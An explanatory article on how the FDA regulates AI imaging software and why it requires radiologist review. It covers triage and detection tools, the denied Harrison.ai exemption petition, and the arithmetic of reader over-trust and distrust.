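# Required radiologist review of AI imaging tools: how it controls risk and what it does to clinical benefit

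## What a clearance is and how imaging AI is used

Imaging AI is software that analyses X-rays, CT scans, mammograms and other medical images for signs of disease. In the United States it counts as a medical device, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows companies to sell most of it only as an aid to a physician who still reads the images. A typical example is BriefCase-Triage, made by the Israeli company Aidoc. On 14 May 2026 the FDA cleared a new version that flags suspected blockages of the brain's arteries on CT angiograms (CT scans with an injected dye that makes the vessels visible). Such a blockage causes a stroke, which destroys more brain tissue with every minute of delay.

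The scan goes to a server, where an algorithm analyzes it. If the algorithm detects a suspected blockage, the specialist gets a pop-up about a minute later with a small, compressed grey preview of the scan. The preview is unmarked and captioned "not for diagnostic use, for prioritization only". All scans, flagged or not, keep their place in the ordinary reading queue. The physician still makes the diagnosis. According to the documents the FDA (2026) published with its decision, "Notified clinicians are responsible for viewing full images per the standard of care."

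That sentence is part of the device's indications for use, which state the condition, patients, users and manner of use that an authorisation covers. For BriefCase-Triage, the condition is defined by a list of named arteries, the patients are adults having a head angiogram, the users are hospital networks and trained specialists, and the use is triage. The wording also matters commercially. Hill (2024) explains in *AI in imaging* that the amount of performance data a regulator wants depends on what the manufacturer claims the device can do, and that regulators look for those claims in marketing material and social media posts as well as official papers. Claiming that a device makes a diagnosis therefore requires more evidence than claiming that it prompts users to open a scan sooner.

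In supervised use, a qualified specialist reviews the images and is responsible for the diagnosis, whatever the AI's output. In autonomous use, someone acts on the AI's result without a specialist reviewing the images.

### Device classes and routes to market

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Class I devices, such as bandages, are the simplest. Most are subject only to general controls, which require the company to register, list its product, follow good manufacturing practice and label the product truthfully. Class II devices carry moderate risk, and the FDA can add special controls, which are testing and labelling requirements that it writes for one type of device. Class III devices, such as pacemakers, carry the highest risk and normally need premarket approval, for which the company must provide its own evidence that the device is safe and effective. Software that helps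 physicians interpret images is now mostly in class II. The FDA's *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2020) moved software that marks suspicious places on an image from class III to class II.

Most class II devices reach the market through a 510(k) clearance, named after a section of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The company must show that its device is substantially equivalent to a predicate, a device already legally on sale. The two must have the same intended use, and any differences in technology must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. The company does not have to show that the device improves patient outcomes. Aidoc's cleared software, for example, used the same algorithm as its predicate, an earlier version of the same product, but could also process one more type of angiogram. The FDA received the submission on 21 April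 and cleared it 23 days later.

A new device must have the same intended use as its predicate, so the review condition tends to pass from one product to the next. The predicate's label has the same sentence about viewing full images. So do the labels of Aidoc's aneurysm software, cleared in January (FDA, 2026), and Rapid SDH, a program for bleeding beneath the skull (FDA, 2023). A company that wanted to drop the condition would in effect be claiming a new use and would probably have no predicate to cite.

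De Novo classification is the route for a new type of low- or moderate-risk device with nothing comparable on the market. If the FDA grants the request, it creates the device type and sets the special controls that later devices of that type must meet. The first device can then serve as a predicate for later ones, as PolicyRisk's *FDA Gives Radiology Detection Software a Regulatory Middle Ground* notes of one such decision. Companies seldom take this route, and it is slow. In the second quarter of 2026 the FDA authorised 84 AI devices by 510(k) and two by De Novo, according to Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos*. Ordinary 510(k)s took a median of 170.5 days, while the two De Novos took 328 and 485.

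### The types of software

*The clinician-AI interface* (McNamara, Yi and Lotter, 2024) sorts the products on the US market into five types by their output and where they fit in the physician's work. The usual names for these types all begin with CAD, which originally stood for computer-aided detection. The table uses these types.

| Type | Output | When the clinician sees it | What the clinician must still do |
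|---|---|---|---|
| Triage (CADt) | A flag on a suspicious examination, with no marks on the image | Before reading | Read every examination in full, flagged or not |
| Detection (CADe) | Marks on suspicious places | While reading | Judge each mark and search the rest of the image |
| Diagnosis (CADx) | A score or category for how suspicious a finding is | While reading | Search for lesions and make the diagnosis |
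| Detection and diagnosis (CADe/x) | Marks, with a score for the lesion or the whole examination | While reading | Judge marks and scores, search the rest, make the diagnosis |
| Autonomous | A finished result | After the analysis, with no specialist reading | Act on the result, for instance by referring the patient |

Triage software has the tightest limits on what it may show. The definition in the FDA's *Product Classification* allows no information from the image analysis beyond triage and notification, though the software may well have computed more. For example, Brainomix 360 Triage Stroke, which the FDA cleared in November 2023, bases its flag on internal results that the physician cannot see. According to its label, the absence of a flag does not rule out a blocked artery, and every patient with a suspected stroke should have an angiogram whatever the output.

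Detection software marks its findings on the image. For example, DeepHealth's chest X-ray program marks the location of suspected abnormalities. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) reported its clearance in September. With CADx, the radiologist has to search the examination for lesions, and the software assesses how worrying a finding is.

Software that drafts the radiologist's written report fits none of the five types. Harrison.ai, an Australian company, announced in *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation for Foundation Model Based Draft Radiology Reporting* (2026) that the FDA had given such a product Breakthrough Device status, which brings priority in review but does not permit the company to sell it.

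All four supervised types need a 510(k) before sale. In a December 2025 notice, the FDA invited comments on a petition to exempt them under certain conditions, and it denied the petition in a letter of 1 April 2026. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*, the agency held that a new device still needs to be examined even if similar ones have been cleared, and that a manufacturer's own monitoring after sale is no substitute for that examination. The FDA's position had not changed by September 2026, when PYMNTS published *FDA Keeps Radiology AI Revenue Tied to Premarket Clearance*.

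McNamara and colleagues counted 104 products that the FDA had authorised between January 2016 and October 2023. Triage software made up 59% of them and detection software 19%. The only autonomous use was screening retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease. The mix varied by disease. All 14 products for bleeding inside the skull were triage tools, while the 14 for breast cancer covered all four supervised types. The evidence the FDA asks for may help explain why triage is so common. McNamara and colleagues note that the core study for a triage tool tests the software alone, without measuring whether physicians do better with it.

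Their count is three years old and covers only software that uses deep learning, the method behind most current image analysis, to assist interpretation. The FDA's own list of AI-enabled devices is much longer because it includes, for example, software that measures organs or sharpens images. The version of 4 September 2026 has 1,614 entries across all specialties, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), and radiology accounts for 135 of the 181 decisions dated in the first half of 2026. There were 1,094 radiology devices by the end of 2025, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*, so the total by the end of June 2026 was about 1,230. Of the 1,430 AI devices of all kinds in AuntMinnie's figures, 1,376 came through the 510(k) route.

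### Reading arrangements and measures

Radiologist review means different things depending on how many radiologists read each examination. In single reading, which is normal for most hospital imaging and for mammography in the United States, one radiologist interprets and reports the examination. Many European breast screening programmes use double reading, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, often without knowing each other's verdict, and a third radiologist or a consensus meeting settles disagreements. In a screening programme, AI can therefore give a single reader a second opinion or replace one of two readers. Replacing one reader is still supervised use, because a radiologist reads every mammogram, but it halves the human reading.

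An invented screening programme illustrates the measures of accuracy. Suppose 10,000 women have a mammogram. The radiologists call 400 back for more tests, and 60 of those have breast cancer. Another 20 women, whose mammograms the radiologists read as normal, are diagnosed with breast cancer before their next screening is due.

- The recall rate is 400 in 10,000, or 4%. (It has nothing to do with a product recall, in which a company corrects or withdraws a faulty device.)
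- The cancer detection rate is 60 in 10,000, or 6 per 1,000 women screened.
- The 20 later cases are interval cancers, a rate of 2 per 1,000.
- Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test picks out: 60 of 80, or 75%.
- Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the test correctly passes. Of the 9,920 women without cancer, 340 had a needless recall and 9,580 did not, which gives 96.6%.

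None of these figures means much alone. Radiologists who recall more women will usually find more cancers but also raise more false alarms. A higher detection rate can also come from finding slow-growing tumours that would never have harmed anyone. Fewer interval cancers are better evidence that screening has caught harmful cancers, although some interval cancers are fast-growing tumours that no reader could have seen at screening.

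A physician also can't judge how far to trust a flag from sensitivity and specificity alone, because that depends on how common the disease is. On the new type of angiogram, Aidoc's software had a sensitivity of 81.4% and a specificity of 85.5%. In 1,000 scans of which 100 show a blockage, the software would flag 81 of the 100 and miss 19, and it would also flag about 130 of the 900 scans without one. Only 38% of its flags would be right, which agrees with the positive predictive value (the share of flags that are correct) of 38.4% in the FDA's documents. The 19 missed blockages would be found only when someone read those scans in the ordinary queue. These figures are also uncertain, because the test set was small enough that the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 72% to 89%. The correct answer for each scan was the majority opinion of expert radiologists, whereas a cancer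 screening study can check its answers by waiting to see who develops cancer.

The main measure for triage software is turnaround time, usually the time from the scan to the radiologist's report, but the endpoint can vary. For Aidoc's first program for bleeding in the head, cleared in 2018, the summary reproduced by Innolitics compares 4.5 minutes until the software's notification with 72.6 minutes until a radiologist opened the examination in usual care. The 4.5 minutes don't include any delay before someone acts on the notification.

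### Three levels of effect

That comparison is one example of a wider problem, that AI can have an effect at one level and none at the next. The first level is the radiologist's decision, such as opening a scan sooner or recalling a woman who would otherwise not have been recalled. The second is diagnosis, meaning whether more patients get a correct one or get it earlier. The third is the patient's health, measured in deaths, disability or the burden of treatment.

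If an AI tool marks a tumour that the radiologist had already noticed, the mark changes nothing. A stroke patient's scan may reach a physician half an hour earlier, but the patient may still have to wait for the team that removes the clot. Finding an extra cancer at screening improves diagnosis, but it helps the woman only if earlier treatment improves her prospects.

Few AI devices have been tested in prospective trials, and fewer still have been evaluated on patient outcomes. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registers and the medical literature for every AI device that the FDA had authorised up to early December 2025, in all specialties. Only 34 of the 1,357 were linked to a registered prospective trial, and three had been evaluated on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital. Such a search can miss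 studies that do not name the commercial product, so the true numbers are probably somewhat higher, but they would have to be many times higher to change the conclusion.

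## What regulators' documents say about why a radiologist must review

The FDA gave its reasons for the review condition in the orders that classified each type of software. The first triage device was ContaCT, Viz.ai's program for checking CT angiograms for blocked brain arteries. Viz.ai requested De Novo classification in September 2017, and the FDA granted it on 13 February 2018. The FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020) added the new device type to federal regulations.

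### The 2020 order on triage software

The order defines triage software largely by the limits already seen in Aidoc's program. The software may not mark the image, and it "does not remove cases from a reading queue". It runs in parallel with the standard of care, which stays the default for every patient. If the software misses a patient's blocked artery, the patient is not flagged for earlier review but still gets the care they would have had without it.

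These limits also help determine the software's regulatory class. In the United States, any type of device that was not on sale before 28 May 1976 starts in class III, whatever its real risk, and stays there until the FDA reclassifies it. The order classifies triage software as moderate-risk only if it fits the definition and meets the special controls. A program that removed normal-looking scans from the queue would not fit the definition, so it would be in class III, and its maker would need premarket approval or a separate De Novo decision.

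The FDA lists five risks for this type of software:

- The software fails to flag a scan with a positive finding, and the patient's care is wrong or late.
- A flag draws attention to one patient, and scans from other patients wait longer.
- Someone runs the software on the wrong kind of patient, or on images from an incompatible scanner.
- The software breaks down and gives late results, wrong results or none.
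- Clinicians treat the flag as a diagnosis, or as help in making one.

Each risk has the same remedy, special controls on testing and labelling. The remedies do not include the radiologist's reading, which appears in the definition as the ordinary care that continues whether or not the software works.

That protects well against the first and fourth risks, because the patient stays in the queue if the program fails to flag a scan or stops working. It protects less well against the second, because other patients' scans wait while the radiologist reads a flagged one. It does not protect against the fifth, where the reading itself is wrong, and the only safeguards are testing and the wording of the label. ContaCT's indications, which Innolitics reproduces, state that clinicians should not rely on the software "to make or confirm diagnosis". The Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society's *Artificial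 Intelligence-based Software* advises manufacturers to repeat in their submissions that a triage device only flags and prioritises. The FDA still found it necessary to remind hospitals of this in a 2022 letter about stroke software.

### The 2025 order on detection and diagnosis software

The FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Computer-Assisted Detection and Diagnosis Software* (2025) is the equivalent order for software that both marks and assesses findings. It took effect on 13 June 2025, but the classification had applied since 24 May 2018, when the FDA authorised OsteoDetect, an Imagen Technologies program that draws a box around suspected wrist fractures. Carey, in *FDA issues final order reclassifying radiological CAD software*, presented the order as a move from class III to class II, but the order added to the regulations a decision that companies had been using for seven years.

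The risks, much the same as for triage, are false positives, false negatives, misuse and breakdown. Triage software has the safeguard of a reading queue that it leaves unchanged, but here the physician sees the software's marks while reading the image, so a wrong mark can directly affect the diagnosis. The definition instead states that the output informs decisions the clinician makes, and that the software is not meant to replace "a complete clinician's review" or the clinician's judgement.

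In its decision summary for OsteoDetect, reproduced in Innolitics' *OsteoDetect*, the FDA warns that users may rely too heavily on the absence of a box, look less carefully at the X-ray and miss a fracture they would otherwise have found. The FDA's answer is that the software is only an adjunct, that the unmarked X-ray is available beside the marked one, and that the special controls apply. Part of this remedy is a label instructing users not to rely too heavily on the software.

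William Hyman, a biomedical engineer, identified this weakness as soon as the FDA had made its decision. In *FDA Defines Radiological Computer Assisted Detection and Diagnosis Software* (2018), he pointed out that users could do anything from acting on a result at once to questioning it deeply every time, and that the FDA had not discussed which it expected. Deep questioning is hard with machine learning because no user can retrace how the software matched an image against a very large dataset. He wrote that it was an open question whether "always use your professional judgment" means anything in practice.

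The reviewer in these rules is not always a radiologist, either. The regulation for detection software refers to review by "a qualified radiologist", but the one for combined detection and diagnosis refers only to a clinician. OsteoDetect's intended users include family doctors, emergency physicians and orthopaedic surgeons as well as radiologists. The FDA counted this as a benefit because the software could bring specialist expertise to emergency rooms that lack it. But the doctors who stand to gain most from a second opinion on a wrist are also the least able to notice errors in it.

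### Where review ranks among ways of controlling risk

ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, ranks the ways to reduce a risk. A manufacturer should first try to design the hazard out. If that is not practicable, it should build in protective measures, such as an alarm or an automatic cut-off. Information for safety, meaning warnings, instructions and training, comes last. A warning, unlike a design that removes the hazard, works only if someone reads it, remembers it and acts on it, even when busy.

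Imaging AI uses all three kinds of risk control. The triage program's design prevents it from taking a scan out of the queue. OsteoDetect has a protective measure in its input stage, which checks details such as the patient's age and the body part and passes on only eligible images. The instruction to review the full images is information for safety. So "radiologist review" covers two safeguards of very different strength. In triage, a radiologist would read the scan even without the software, whether or not anyone heeds the label. With software that marks the image, the physician still reads it, but how independently depends on their own discipline and on the instructions.

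Regulators recognise that people can trust a machine too much. Hill describes a companion document to ISO 14971, written for machine learning and recognised by the FDA, that lists "overtrust" as one of four groups of risks. That group includes overconfidence, the user's workload and the user's confidence in their own ability.

International guidance gives considerable weight to the role of the human decision-maker. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, through which national regulators agree common guidance, uses a grid, which Hill reproduces, to grade medical software by the seriousness of the patient's condition and the purpose of the software's output. Category IV is the highest risk.

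| Patient's condition | Output treats or diagnoses | Output drives clinical management | Output informs clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

Stroke is a critical condition, so software that diagnoses it is in category IV. The same algorithm, with the same error rate, is in category II if it only informs a physician who makes the diagnosis. The category changes solely because the stated use is different, and the grid does not account for how often the physician would catch a mistake.

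Triage software gets only part of the reduction. The forum's 2014 text lists triage, along with helping a physician reach a definitive diagnosis, among the uses that drive clinical management, so a stroke triage tool belongs in category III. The grid has no legal force in the United States, where a device's class depends on the FDA's orders, but under both the grid and the orders, putting a human decision between the output and the patient lowers the risk category.

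### How the indication sets the evidence

The stated use also determines what a company must prove under current US federal regulations, which are published online in the eCFR. A triage device must provide effective triage, for example by shortening the time until a clinician looks at an urgent scan, and its maker must report how accurate the software is alone. The maker does not have to show that physicians diagnose better with it. For the other three types, the company must show that readers perform better with the software than without it. The requirements are heaviest for the combined type, whose maker must measure the software alone and also test it with readers whose training, certification and years of experience match those of the intended users.

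That second test is usually a reader study, in which several clinicians interpret the same cases with and without the software. *From X-Rays to AI*, a guide to US rules from the same professional society, says health authorities often expect a fully crossed design, where every reader reads every case, because readers differ so much.

On 1,000 wrist images, the OsteoDetect software alone had a sensitivity of 92.1% and a specificity of 90.2%. When 24 clinicians read 200 cases with and without it, the software raised their sensitivity from 74.7% to 80.3% and their specificity from 88.9% to 91.4%. The main measure, the area under the curve, rose from 0.840 to 0.889. It combines sensitivity and specificity, and runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect discrimination. With that gain in sensitivity, clinicians would find about 56 more fractures in 1,000 patients with a broken wrist.

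Readers using the software still found a smaller share of fractures than the software had found alone. The two tests used different cases, so the reader study's cases may just have been harder. The gap is also consistent with clinicians overruling correct boxes. The FDA concluded from these results that using OsteoDetect was unlikely to increase false-positive or false-negative diagnoses compared with current practice. This conclusion is about physicians using the software, which the reader study tested directly. Both tests were retrospective, each used images from a single site, and the readers knew they were in a study.

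Tests of this kind are uncommon across radiology AI. For *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology*, Sivakumar, Lue and Kundu (2025) reviewed the FDA's public summaries for devices authorised up to June 2024. Of 717 radiology devices with a summary, 208 (29%) had some kind of clinical testing. Only 56 (8%) were tested with a human operator, and 33 (5%) were tested prospectively. Six had all three kinds of testing. Sivakumar and colleagues stress that few companies tested their products with a person, although most of these products are used that way.

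The 8% figure should be read with caution because the FDA's list includes a lot of software that manages, measures or cleans up images, and the two most common product codes in the review were of that kind. The rules for those products do not require a reader study, and neither do the rules for triage software. The share would be much higher among devices that mark or score findings. Some summaries also omit tests that the company carried out. Even so, for triage software, the largest group of products that help with interpretation, the FDA accepts a physician's review as a safeguard without requiring anyone to measure how physicians carry it out.

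### Hill's argument that supervision costs impact

Hill reviewed the indications for the AI radiology devices that the FDA had authorised in the three years to July 2023. These devices included 26 triage products, more than two-thirds of them for head CT in acute brain injury. He repeatedly found the same phrases about parallel use and clinicians' duty to review the full images. He took them as a sign that the risks of inadequate performance "currently need to be mitigated by ensuring significant clinical supervision". Because of this supervision, such devices supplement existing work and change little of it. Hill expected their effect to be "more incremental than disruptive", and argued that developers who want a larger effect will have to provide more rigorous risk analysis and performance testing.

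The FDA's documents support the first half of the argument well. The OsteoDetect summary says, in almost the same terms, that adjunct use reduces the risks. The second half is a forecast that Hill made from labels, without data on patient outcomes. Supervised software may still improve diagnosis, since OsteoDetect's readers were fully in charge and found more fractures when they used it. Required review does rule out the gains that depend on removing the human reader, which are saving the radiologist's time and providing a finished result where no radiologist is available.

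Hill also sorts imaging AI into five groups by how much each could change care. Of the two he considers most disruptive, one detects disease signatures spread across many features of an image, and the other predicts what will happen to the patient. Both give information that a radiologist could not get by reading the scan, so supervision is a weaker safeguard for them. A radiologist can check a box around a fracture by looking at the bone, but has nothing comparable to look at when a program predicts that an aneurysm will rupture.

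### The Harrison.ai petition

In October 2025 Harrison.ai petitioned the FDA to change the balance between testing before sale and checks afterwards for all four supervised types of software. Under the proposal, a company that already held a clearance could release further products without a new 510(k). A triage clearance would allow only further triage products, but a clearance for any of the other three types would allow products of all three, because their special controls are very similar. Companies could still use the ordinary 510(k) route if they preferred.

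In exchange, manufacturers would have to monitor performance after sale, make the AI's results exportable and include the instructions for use in the software. They could supply the device only to sites that had a training programme for it, and the main users would have to be able to interpret the images without it. The review condition would stay the same, so physicians would still make the diagnosis, but with software that the FDA had not examined.

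The company complained that the US system is too slow and too narrow for AI. According to Carey, in *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*, it claimed there is an "innovation gap" because manufacturers cut their products down for the American market and seek clearance for a few closely defined tasks, while hospitals in Europe get the full version. The company also argued that the FDA already had the legal power to grant the request, having made partial exemptions in 2018.

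The law gave the FDA 180 days to answer the petition, which would otherwise have counted as granted. In its notice, the FDA (2025) listed four factors it considers before exempting a moderate-risk device. The device type should have no significant history of false claims or inherent risks. The characteristics it needs to work safely should be well established. Changes to a device should be unlikely to put it in a different class. The remaining factor, which caused the most interesting argument, is that changes that could affect safety should either be "readily detectable by users" before they cause harm or not materially increase the risk of injury or wrong diagnosis.

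#### What the radiologists' societies told the FDA

The two main American radiology societies responded differently to the petition. The American College of Radiology (2026), which represents more than 40,000 physicians and physicists, neither endorsed the petition nor rejected it outright, and spent most of its letter on conditions. It said that if the FDA granted the exemption, a company's earlier clearance should be for the same type of device and for closely related images. Experience with chest CT could count towards abdominal CT, but experience with flat chest X-rays should not count towards CT, and a clearance for a narrow program should not cover one built on a general-purpose foundation model. The college also wanted a public summary for each device, a national registry of performance, and audits.

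Its members worried that if the FDA examined fewer products before sale, hospitals would have to find out whether the products worked, which nobody pays them to do. Large centres might manage this, but small practices would have to rely on the manufacturer's claims.

The college was closer to the company than to the FDA on one point. It strongly supported restricting these devices to people qualified to read the images unaided. If the FDA required this, the college wrote, reader studies might matter less, and the agency could consider accepting tests of the software alone. But besides showing whether weak readers improve, a reader study can also reveal that good readers get worse because the software distracts them or leads them to abandon a correct finding. Tests of the software alone can't show this.

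The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2026) opposed the exemption, arguing that it would shift risk from developers to patients and clinicians. It also argued that radiology AI differs from most devices because its failures "may be silent". A failing algorithm produces missed findings and late diagnoses that look like ordinary ones, whereas a broken pump stops or sounds an alarm. RSNA added that many practices find that a product doesn't perform as expected on their own patients, and that small changes in software or input can shift its results. It also wanted changes to the present system, with mandatory rules for companies to plan their updates in advance and with radiologists as well as vendors reporting deviations directly to the FDA.

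#### The denial and the company's answer

The FDA refused the exemption on 1 April 2026, 19 days before the deadline. *This Week at FDA* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that the agency argued that the exemption was against the public interest and that it could not legally grant it. *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* (Carey) gives the fullest account of the 16-page letter. The FDA held that it can learn little about a company's next product from one clearance, since each disease needs its own data, clinical expertise and way of establishing the right answer. The types of device are not interchangeable either, because finding a lesion is a different task from scoring one that the user has already found. The petition would also have let manufacturers judge whether their own monitoring plans were adequate, with no way for the FDA to evaluate them.

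According to the letter, over several years the FDA put on hold every 510(k) it later cleared under one product code for this kind of software. The reasons always included problems with performance testing or its results, and in many cases the company already had a clearance for similar software. To the FDA, this showed that experience is no guarantee. Harrison.ai argued in *Closing the AI Innovation Gap* (2026) that if every applicant fails at first, the standard itself deserves a closer look. The figure can't settle this disagreement, because a hold is a request for more information, which may mean a serious flaw or a missing table, and the figure covers only one product code, which the published accounts do not identify. It does show that review before sale led companies to supply information they had left out.

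The company accepted the result and now asks the FDA instead to treat tests of the software alone as the main evidence, to accept more data from abroad, and to count time saved by clinicians as a benefit in its own right. The letter had suggested predetermined change control plans, under which the FDA agrees in advance to specified future updates. Harrison.ai replied that these don't solve its main problem, the cost of proving that a product works when it looks for more than 100 findings at once. OsteoDetect's reader study needed 200 cases and 24 readers for a single kind of fracture. One X-ray can count towards several findings, so testing 100 findings would not take 100 times the work, but a study would still need enough examples of each rare finding.

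Harrison.ai argues that reader studies, which test how people perform with the software, can be dropped because clinicians "routinely verify and contextualize AI recommendations". The FDA treats this testing and the required review as separate safeguards. Harrison.ai's proposal relies heavily on review, since it uses review as the reason to drop the testing.

### Whether users can detect the software's errors

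The petition also claimed that radiologists would readily notice software changes that affected safety, by looking at the images or by routine testing. The FDA rejected this claim. According to Carey, it reasoned that nobody may know a given patient's true disease state until after the software's output has led to a misdiagnosis. In breast screening, a physician often cannot tell a true alarm from a false one without a biopsy.

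This seems to conflict with labels that depend on the physician's review, because the purpose of that review is open to question if a radiologist can't tell when the software is wrong.

Part of the answer is that the two statements concern different things. The petition had to meet a test about changes in a device, and a change in performance shows up only over many cases. Suppose a radiologist reads 5,000 screening mammograms a year, 30 of them with cancer. If the software's sensitivity falls from 90% to 80%, the number of cancers it leaves unmarked rises from three to six. No one would notice that change while reading scans, and some of those cancers would be found only a year or two later.

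Under the label, the radiologist reviews one patient at a time and has to reach the right answer from the images. If she sees a tumour that the software left unmarked and recalls the woman, she has prevented the harm, even if nobody recognises that the software failed.

Careful review may even make a decline in the AI's performance harder to detect. The American College of Radiology told the FDA that radiologists who disagree with the AI rarely interrupt their work to file a report and instead just write their own opinion. The FDA's incident database depends on these reports, so it misses most of the disagreements that review resolves.

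The distinction resolves only part of the conflict, because the FDA's biopsy example is about a single patient. When a radiologist's impression of a suspicious mark on a mammogram differs from the software's output, she often cannot tell that day which is right. Her review is then a second fallible opinion. The FDA concedes this in its letter when it describes software output leading to a misdiagnosis, since under the label a physician would have reviewed that case too.

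The FDA's position is coherent if review reduces errors but doesn't reliably catch them, and if something else measures how many get through. For software that marks or scores findings, the reader study partly measures this before sale. For triage software, the queue serves this purpose. The position would be incoherent if the FDA relied on review alone, and both the college's suggestion about reader studies and the company's proposals would move the FDA in that direction.

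### Other rules that call for a physician

Removing the review condition from a device's label would not by itself let American hospitals do without a radiologist. The Mammography Quality Standards Act of 1992 and the FDA's regulations require a qualified interpreting physician to read every mammogram. The physician must complete specific training before starting and then read at least 960 examinations every two years. Even if the FDA authorised software to read mammograms autonomously, screening clinics would still need that physician until the mammography rules changed.

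European law is less specific. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems, which include most AI in medical devices, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or override the output. The article does not mention physicians or require anyone to read each image. A hospital could arguably satisfy it by supervising a system's overall operation. European bodies have certified a few imaging products for autonomous use under the separate rules for medical devices. As adopted in 2024, the Act applies these duties to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing that to August 2028.

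The profession's resistance to autonomous use predates the Harrison.ai petition. In June 2020, after an FDA workshop on the subject, the American College of Radiology and the Radiological Society of North America wrote jointly to the agency. They thought it unlikely that the FDA could give reasonable assurance that autonomous imaging AI was safe and effective without more rigorous testing and surveillance. Radiologists have an obvious interest in opposing autonomous use, as manufacturers do in supporting it, but the societies' point about evidence does not depend on their motives. At that time, the FDA had authorised autonomous image reading only for diabetic eye disease, under special controls written for that purpose.

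### Software that drafts the report

Report-drafting AI analyses the images and writes the findings in prose, which a radiologist then corrects and signs. US law exempts some decision-support software from device regulation, but not software that analyses medical images, so these programs need FDA authorisation. This reasoning doesn't apply to programs that only tidy up the radiologist's own dictation, because they don't analyse the scan. None of the four regulations for supervised software describes a written report as the output, so the first report-drafting product may have to go through De Novo classification, with special controls of its own. Harrison.ai's drafting product has a Breakthrough designation, but that doesn't settle whether De Novo classification will be needed.

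This formally counts as supervised use, as long as the radiologist reviews the images as well as the text, but the review is a different job. OsteoDetect's output is a single finding about one bone, which the clinician can check by comparing the box with the X-ray. A drafted chest report may contain a dozen statements, most of them describing normal findings, and the radiologist has to check each against the images. If the draft leaves out a small nodule, the radiologist has no statement to check and will find the nodule only by searching the scan as if there were no draft.

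## The arithmetic of what review can and cannot change

A radiologist who reviews an AI tool's output has to accept its correct flags and also find the disease it left unflagged. Let s be the software's sensitivity, a the chance that she accepts a correct flag, and b the chance that she finds a lesion the software missed. Together they find this share of the disease:

assisted sensitivity = s·a + (1 − s)·b

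Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, used the same relation to express the chance of a miss in breast screening.

In a hypothetical example, 2,000 patients have a disease, the software has a sensitivity of 85%, and a radiologist accepts 95% of its correct flags and finds 55% of the patients it missed. The software flags 1,700 patients, and she accepts 1,615 of those flags. She also finds 165 of the other 300 patients, for a total of 1,780, or 89%. If she trusts the software too much and searches unflagged scans less carefully, she might find only 25% of the patients it missed. The total would then be 1,690, ten fewer than the software found alone. If she instead distrusts the software and accepts only 85% of its correct flags, but still finds 55% of the patients it missed, the total is 1,610.

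False positives follow the same pattern. Let f be the share of healthy patients whom the software flags, c the chance that the reader accepts a false flag, and d the chance that she calls a healthy, unflagged scan abnormal:

assisted false-positive rate = f·c + (1 − f)·d

The table sets f at 10% and adds invented values for c and d.

| Use of the software | a | b | c | d | Sensitivity | False-positive rate |
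|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | – | – | – | – | 85.0% | 10.0% |
| Careful review | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 89.0% | 6.6% |
| Over-trust | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 84.5% | 7.8% |
| Distrust | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 80.5% | 5.1% |

The over-trusting reader has a lower sensitivity than the software alone, but her review still has value. Among 10,000 women screened, 80 of them with cancer, she would miss less than one additional cancer on average and spare about 218 healthy women a false alarm, a trade-off many programmes would accept.

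How good the result looks also depends on the comparison. Suppose that without software the same radiologist would find 80% of the lesions the software flags and 55% of those it misses. Her unaided sensitivity would be about 76%, so she does better with the software in all three cases, even when she over-trusts or distrusts it. The FDA's reader studies compare assisted readers with unaided ones, while people who argue for autonomous use compare assisted readers with the software alone. Assisted readers can do better than unaided readers without doing better than the software alone.

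### Why better software makes review harder to justify

Review raises sensitivity above the software's own only if the reader finds more lesions that the software missed than she dismisses among those it correctly flagged, or (1 − s)·b > s·(1 − a). If the software finds 85% of lesions (s) and the reader accepts 95% of its correct flags (a), she has to find more than 28% of the lesions it missed (b). If the software finds 95% of lesions, she has to find more than 95% of those it missed, because there are fewer missed lesions to find and more correct flags to dismiss. A reader who finds 55% of the missed lesions would bring total sensitivity to 89% with the weaker software and 93% with the better software, which finds 95% on its own.

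Assisted sensitivity cannot rise above the higher of a and b, however good the software becomes. Strigini and colleagues likewise point out that better software cannot reduce misses below the rate at which readers fail on cases the software got right. That limit changes only if the readers change. Readers could become less attentive as the software improves, but screening readers see so few cancers that they might not notice the improvement.

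*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reaches a related result with a more general model. A person who combined their own evidence with the AI's perfectly would always add something, so automation would never be the best choice. The model then assumes that people make a common mistake called correlation neglect, treating overlapping evidence as if it were independent. Under this assumption, the AI alone does better than the assisted human once its capability passes a certain level. If the overlap is severe, that level is the human's own capability. The proof concerns an idealised decision-maker, so it shows that such a threshold can exist but not whether imaging AI has reached it.

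### Errors that reader and software share

A second check is most useful when the two checkers fail on different cases. If their errors were independent, software that missed 15% of cancers and a reader who missed 25% would both miss only 3.75%. But some cancers, such as a faint tumour in dense breast tissue, are hard for both to detect, so the share that both miss is probably higher.

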